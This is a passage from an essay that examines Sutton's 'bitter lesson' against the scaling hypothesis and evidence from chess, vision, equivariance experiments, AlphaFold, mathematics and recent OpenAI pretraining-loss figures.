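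Sutton's short version of the lesson combines the two. In May 2026 he posted a 26-word restatement, which he recalled in the Sequoia Capital interview. He advises researchers not to let human knowledge distract them, and to focus on methods that scale with computation, like search and learning. When an interviewer suggested that he meant scaling with computation rather than with data, Sutton corrected this to "rather than scaling with human input", which keeps the contrast with human knowledge in the claim.

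Without that part, the lesson is nearly true by definition. Let A(c) be the performance of a method that keeps improving without limit as its computation c grows, and suppose that a rival levels off at some fixed performance b. Then there must be an amount of computation c* such that

A(c) > b whenever c > c*

and nobody needs to run an experiment to find this out. The interesting questions are which methods really do keep improving, and whether anyone can afford c*. The inequality also has no bearing on a rival that contains plenty of human knowledge and still gets better with more computation, as Stockfish does.

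The LessWrong commenter who asked what else anyone would expect was making a similar complaint about Go. The second commenter brought human knowledge back in, replying that the claim was that programs without hand-written heuristics would increasingly beat programs with them as computers grew faster. The first commenter accepted this but doubted that AlphaZero was independent of its field, since it would need substantial changes to play many other kinds of board game.

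I think the second commenter's reply succeeds, but only for the broad reading.

AlphaZero could have refuted only the part of Sutton's claim about human knowledge, which the narrow reading leaves out. Sutton said in 2026 that the result "could have gone either way".

### The lesson as a rule of thumb

Perhaps none of this matters if the lesson is only a guide for researchers, as Nielsen treats it. Karpathy sees it as "something platonic to pursue, not necessarily to reach". He thinks people shape today's language models at every stage, from the training text to the practice tasks, but he still considers the models "practically" faithful to the lesson, at least compared with much of what came before.

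A rule like this doesn't have to be certain to justify a bet. Nielsen quotes the writer Gwern Branwen on OpenAI's early decision to bet everything on scale. OpenAI lacked DeepMind's long-term funding and enormous staff, so it could not have won by copying DeepMind's approach, and it had little to lose if the bet failed.

But a rule of thumb still needs a track record. One storm doesn't refute the sailors' rule that a red sky at night means good weather, but anyone can count how often the rule works. If the lesson is a heuristic, it should be tested the same way, by counting hits and misses rather than looking for a single counterexample. Karpathy reports that researchers ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled" to judge whether it will work or is even worth pursuing. If they drop the ideas that fail this test, they never learn how many would have succeeded, so the lesson can look more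 reliable than it is.

### What the scaling hypothesis adds

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) ask whether evidence could refute the idea that the cognitive ability of AI models grows with computation. They name Sutton's lesson as one of two observations behind this hypothesis, and they split the hypothesis into a weak and a strong version.

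In the weak version, a model's error on data that it has not seen before falls as a power law:

error = a × (computation)^k

where a and k are constants and k is negative. This is falsifiable, because the error might stop falling. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite values of k between −0.07 and −0.35 for different tasks, and the difference is enormous in practice. Halving the error takes about 7 times as much computation at −0.35, and about 20,000 times as much at −0.07. If computation per dollar doubled every two years, the same budget would get there in about six years in one case and 29 in the other. Both methods "scale", so the word alone doesn't tell a researcher which of them will overtake a hand-built rival within a career.

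Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find the weak version uninteresting by itself, since people care about error only because they think it is connected to ability. In the strong version, new abilities emerge suddenly and unpredictably as the error falls. They argue that this version is not falsifiable as it stands, and call it "an empty check that yields no empirical cash". If nobody can say which ability will appear or when, no result can contradict the forecast.

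The choice of measure adds to the problem because it can make steady improvement look like a sudden new skill. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), who found that apparent jumps in arithmetic ability disappeared when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time will get the whole answer right only about 3% of the time. If it improves steadily to 90% per digit, its score on whole answers rises to 59%. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers use several measures and register their predictions before they run the experiment.

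This advice applies to Sutton, whose forecast also lacks a task, a date and an amount of computation. Their verdict on the strong scaling hypothesis doesn't apply to him, though. Emergent abilities are unpredictable by definition, so a precise forecast would contradict that hypothesis, whereas a defender of Sutton can add a date without contradicting anything he wrote. Sutton's claim also compares methods, so to test it, researchers have to give two methods the same growing amount of computation and see which performs better, rather than track one method's curve. If the error of language models stopped falling, that would refute the weak scaling hypothesis but not Sutton's claim, because he has been expecting them to hit a limit.

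## What measurements and later results show

A fair test of Sutton's claim has to specify in advance the task, which method counts as built on human knowledge, the range of computation, and the deadline. In computer vision, even the choice of images can favor one method over another. Tsotsos argued in *Why Does Data-Driven Beat Theory-Driven Computer Vision?* (2019) that deep learning owes part of its dominance to changes in how researchers run their tests. The older, theory-driven algorithms work best within certain ranges of camera settings, which the common vision datasets match poorly.

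Here is an invented example of a fair test. Let C be the available computation relative to today, so that C = 1 now, and suppose that two methods have these error rates:

knowledge-built method: 0.30 × C^(−0.05)

general method: 0.60 × C^(−0.10)

Today the general method makes twice as many errors, but it improves faster as computation grows. The curves meet where C^0.05 = 2, at C = 2^20, or about a million times today's computation. Both error rates are then 0.15, and with more computation than that, the general method makes fewer errors.

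Whether this counts as a success depends on the deadline. If computation per dollar doubles every two years and the budget stays the same, the curves take 40 years to meet. After 25 years the general method would still be behind, with an error rate of 0.25 against 0.19, so Sutton's claim would fail a test with a 25-year limit. If spending also rose, so that computation doubled every six months, the general method would catch up in ten years and the claim would pass.

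If both exponents were 0.05, the general method would always make twice as many errors, and the lesson would be false for this task. If the general method's exponent were 0.06 instead of 0.10, it would need about 10^30 times today's computation to catch up. Researchers therefore have to measure the exponents precisely.

### Sixty years of computing power

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power and calculated how much of the variation in performance the line explained.

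| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | error smaller by about ⅓ °F | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Offshore oil drilling (BP only) | success rate up 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

Elo points measure playing strength, and a player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80% against them. The chess records run from 1957 to 2019, so they are much better evidence than a few famous matches. They support Sutton's view that progress has depended heavily on growing computation.

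But a program's performance can improve because of a faster computer or a better algorithm, and the two usually happen together. In their conclusion, Thompson and colleagues credit half or more of all improvement to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". They also cite a study that found a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to reach that level in 1997, so better programming can replace a great deal of hardware. A defender of Sutton can reply that programmers refine modern chess programs over huge numbers of test games, which means much of the computation was done before the program ran on the old PC.

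Weather forecasting raises a different problem, because more computation there made built-in human knowledge more useful instead of replacing it. Forecasters use physicists' equations for wind, pressure and heat. The US weather agency increased its computing power nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017, and its forecasts improved because it could solve those equations on a finer grid. Computation likewise made the equations for how seismic waves travel through rock more useful to oil companies. Learned weather models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast have since begun to rival the physics-based ones, though they train on records that physics-based models helped to produce.

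These data show that computation matters, which few of Sutton's critics deny. But Thompson and colleagues didn't separate programs that use general methods from those built on human knowledge, so the data don't show that general methods work better.

### Twenty years of vision papers

Yousefi and Collins (2024) attempted that kind of sorting in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*. They randomly sampled 200 papers a year from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, for 2005 to 2024. Three language models scored each paper from 0 to 10 on five scales, using its title and abstract. Three of the scales measured how far the paper favoured learning over human engineering, how far it favoured search over hand-made rules, and whether its method would keep improving with more computation.

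The three models agreed moderately well on four of the five scales, and best on learning versus engineering. They hardly agreed at all on the fifth, which measured whether a paper followed fundamental principles of computation instead of imitating human thought. The agreement on the other four is some evidence against the charge that Sutton's terms can mean anything, but it is weak because language models learn from similar text and may share the same habits, and no human checked their scores.

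Yousefi and Collins then compared the scores with each paper's citation count. In most years the total score explained less than 5% of the variation in citations. That share rose from 2015 onward, after deep learning had taken over the field, and passed 15% in some years. They conclude that the bitter lesson has become increasingly important in computer vision.

Citations measure influence, though, and influence depends partly on fashion. Researchers who have switched to deep learning will cite deep-learning papers whether or not another approach would have worked better with the same money. The hand-designed SIFT features were also highly cited in the 2000s. If citations showed which methods were best, they would also count against search, one of the two methods Sutton recommends. When Yousefi and Collins analysed the five scales together, papers that favoured search had fewer citations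 in every year from 2016 to 2021. They warn that the scales overlap too much for such separate figures to be reliable. The most likely explanation for the result is that vision researchers had little use for search.

### Built-in structure at larger scales

Experiments that change one piece of built-in knowledge while holding computation equal are much more informative. In vision, the obvious piece to change is convolution. A vision transformer mostly does without it. It cuts the image into patches and learns from data how they relate.

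The Google researchers who introduced the vision transformer in 2020 found that convolutional networks, which have simple ideas about space built in, did better when both kinds trained on about a million pictures, but that transformers did better with 300 million. This looks like the reversal Sutton would expect, and it supports his advice to leave such ideas out. But in 2023 a Google DeepMind team reported in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* that convolutional networks performed about as well as leading transformers when given as much computation as others had spent on those transformers. This suggests that building in ideas about space does no harm at large scale, which goes against Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge eventually holds a method back.

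The form of the data also matters. A vision laboratory at Brown University (2026) considers the bitter lesson true of computer vision, but notes that models of three-dimensional objects need far less data than models of flat images. One generator of 3D shapes was trained on fewer than a million objects, and 150,000 scans are enough to train a model of medical CT images. The laboratory says researchers still need to measure this advantage properly. If measurements confirm it, a human decision about which data to collect could save a great deal of computation.

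Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, came closest to the fair test described above. A network is equivariant if turning its input turns its output in the same way:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

where x is the input, f is the network and g is a rotation, a reflection or a shift in position. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, while an equivariant one has it built in. The team trained both kinds of transformer to predict how solid objects move as they fall and collide, using between 10^16 and 10^19 arithmetic operations for each. The best error at each budget followed these curves:

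ordinary transformer: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant transformer: 0.14 / C^0.236

where C is now the number of operations. The equivariant model had about half the error at every budget they tested. By these formulas, an ordinary transformer needs about twelve times as much computation to match an equivariant one trained with 10^18 operations.

The ordinary transformer has a slightly larger exponent, so it would catch up at about 10^27 operations if the curves continued. That is a hundred million times the largest compute budget in the experiment, and Brehmer and colleagues say they can't make claims beyond the range they studied. The difference between the exponents is also within the margin of error, and if they are equal, the ordinary model would never catch up. Sutton's forecast therefore fails on this task at every scale tested, but nobody knows whether it would hold at a much larger scale.

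The result has two other limits. The team counted idealised operations, but two models with the same count could differ tenfold in real training time. The equivariant model was harder to run efficiently, and a tenfold slowdown would cancel most of its advantage. The ordinary transformer also had some built-in knowledge, because the designers forced both models to keep each object rigid. The experiment therefore compared a model with more built-in knowledge to one with less, and most real choices are also of this kind.

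When training data were scarce, the ordinary model could match the equivariant one if the team repeatedly trained it on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the same examples. This technique, data augmentation, replaces built-in structure with computation. But somebody still has to know that rotation doesn't change the physics, so it also illustrates Brooks's complaint that human knowledge has moved into the training data.

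### AlphaFold

Sutton couldn't have selected protein folding for its outcome, because the breakthrough came after his essay. In late 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. It learned from a public archive of known structures and far outperformed methods built by hand over decades, which favours Sutton's argument. But its designers also used a lot of knowledge about biology and geometry. The system compared each protein with its evolutionary relatives, because parts of a protein that mutate together often touch, and its final stage had rotational symmetry built in.

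AlphaFold 3, from 2024, helps to separate the two explanations. Brehmer and colleagues report that its designers found no benefit in equivariance and used data augmentation instead. So a piece of built-in knowledge that had seemed important turned out to be unnecessary, as Sutton would have predicted. But this wasn't a controlled experiment, because the designers changed other parts at the same time and extended the system to more kinds of molecule. The system also still uses evolutionarily related sequences.

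It is also unknown how much of the progress came from computation. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from the main protein-folding contest but could work out the computing power for only five systems. A more recent essay, *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, argues that improvement since AlphaFold has been only marginal, even though investment has grown by orders of magnitude. The archive of known structures grew only from about 140,000 in 2018 to roughly 240,000. If a shortage of structures is the cause, extra computation can't help much until laboratories measure more proteins, but the essay treats the shortage as a doubtful explanation.

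Researchers disagree about how much built-in structure future AI for science will use. In *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, a doctoral student in molecular modelling expects systems that generate molecules to drop built-in symmetry in favour of scale, while systems that simulate molecules or predict their properties keep it. Weber (2026) disagrees with Sutton more strongly, arguing that the next generation of AI for science will require smaller models with geometric structure built in. Neither forecast has a date, but either could turn out wrong, and researchers can check the particular kinds of system each one describes.

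### Mathematics

Results in mathematics since 2019 support Sutton's claim more clearly. In July 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and AlphaGeometry 2 relied partly on a hand-built engine for geometric deduction. A year later, general language models reached gold-medal standard on problems in ordinary English.

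Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased general model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model mostly worked from a single prompt per problem. A general model produced these results, although in 2024 it would have been reasonable to expect research mathematics to need a specialised prover with a lot of built-in logic.

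General systems clearly beat specialised ones here, but the result is weaker evidence that computation beats human knowledge, because AlphaProof also learned by trial and error and the general models start from mathematics that people have written down. Nobody has published a comparison that gives a specialised prover the same computation as OpenAI's model, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

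### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

The newest measurements are the pretraining losses of OpenAI's large language models, which the company's chief scientist published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026 (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before any later training, predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

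Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

Pachocki writes that today's varied techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. That is close to Sutton's picture of a general method that improves with scale. But a faster fall in loss could come from more computation, better methods or better data. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) gives an explanation that involves the first two, saying that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary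 human research all at once, using computing power that had built up in the meantime.

The curve may also be less dramatic than it looks. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. The blog's author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data.

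Loss also misses much of the progress before 2026. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out this stage. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability and attributes it to reasoning models, which rely on reinforcement learning. These gains fit Sutton's argument well, because models learn from experience in this stage.

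Better methods account for a large share of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, which imply that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls roughly three- or fourfold each year. People invented most of these improvements. Whether they count for or against Sutton depends on the kind of method, because he accepts human inventions as long as they scale with computation.

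Some inventions contain little knowledge of any task and work better the more computation they get. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a network for each piece of text. It might save about 10% in a run of 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. An invention like this supports Sutton because its value comes from scale.

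Improvements in data are harder to classify. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with every combination of the public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. In training runs of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient over those years, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or less than twofold a year. That is well below the other estimates, perhaps because methods like the one Davidson describes have little effect in such small experiments.

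The gains from data come from collecting more web pages and from extracting and filtering them better. By Javed's vacation test, these gains support Sutton's argument only if the filtering would keep improving without engineers. OpenAI's loss figures can't show whether filtering improved without engineers in 2026, because the chart plots each model's loss against its release date rather than the computation, data and human work that went into it.
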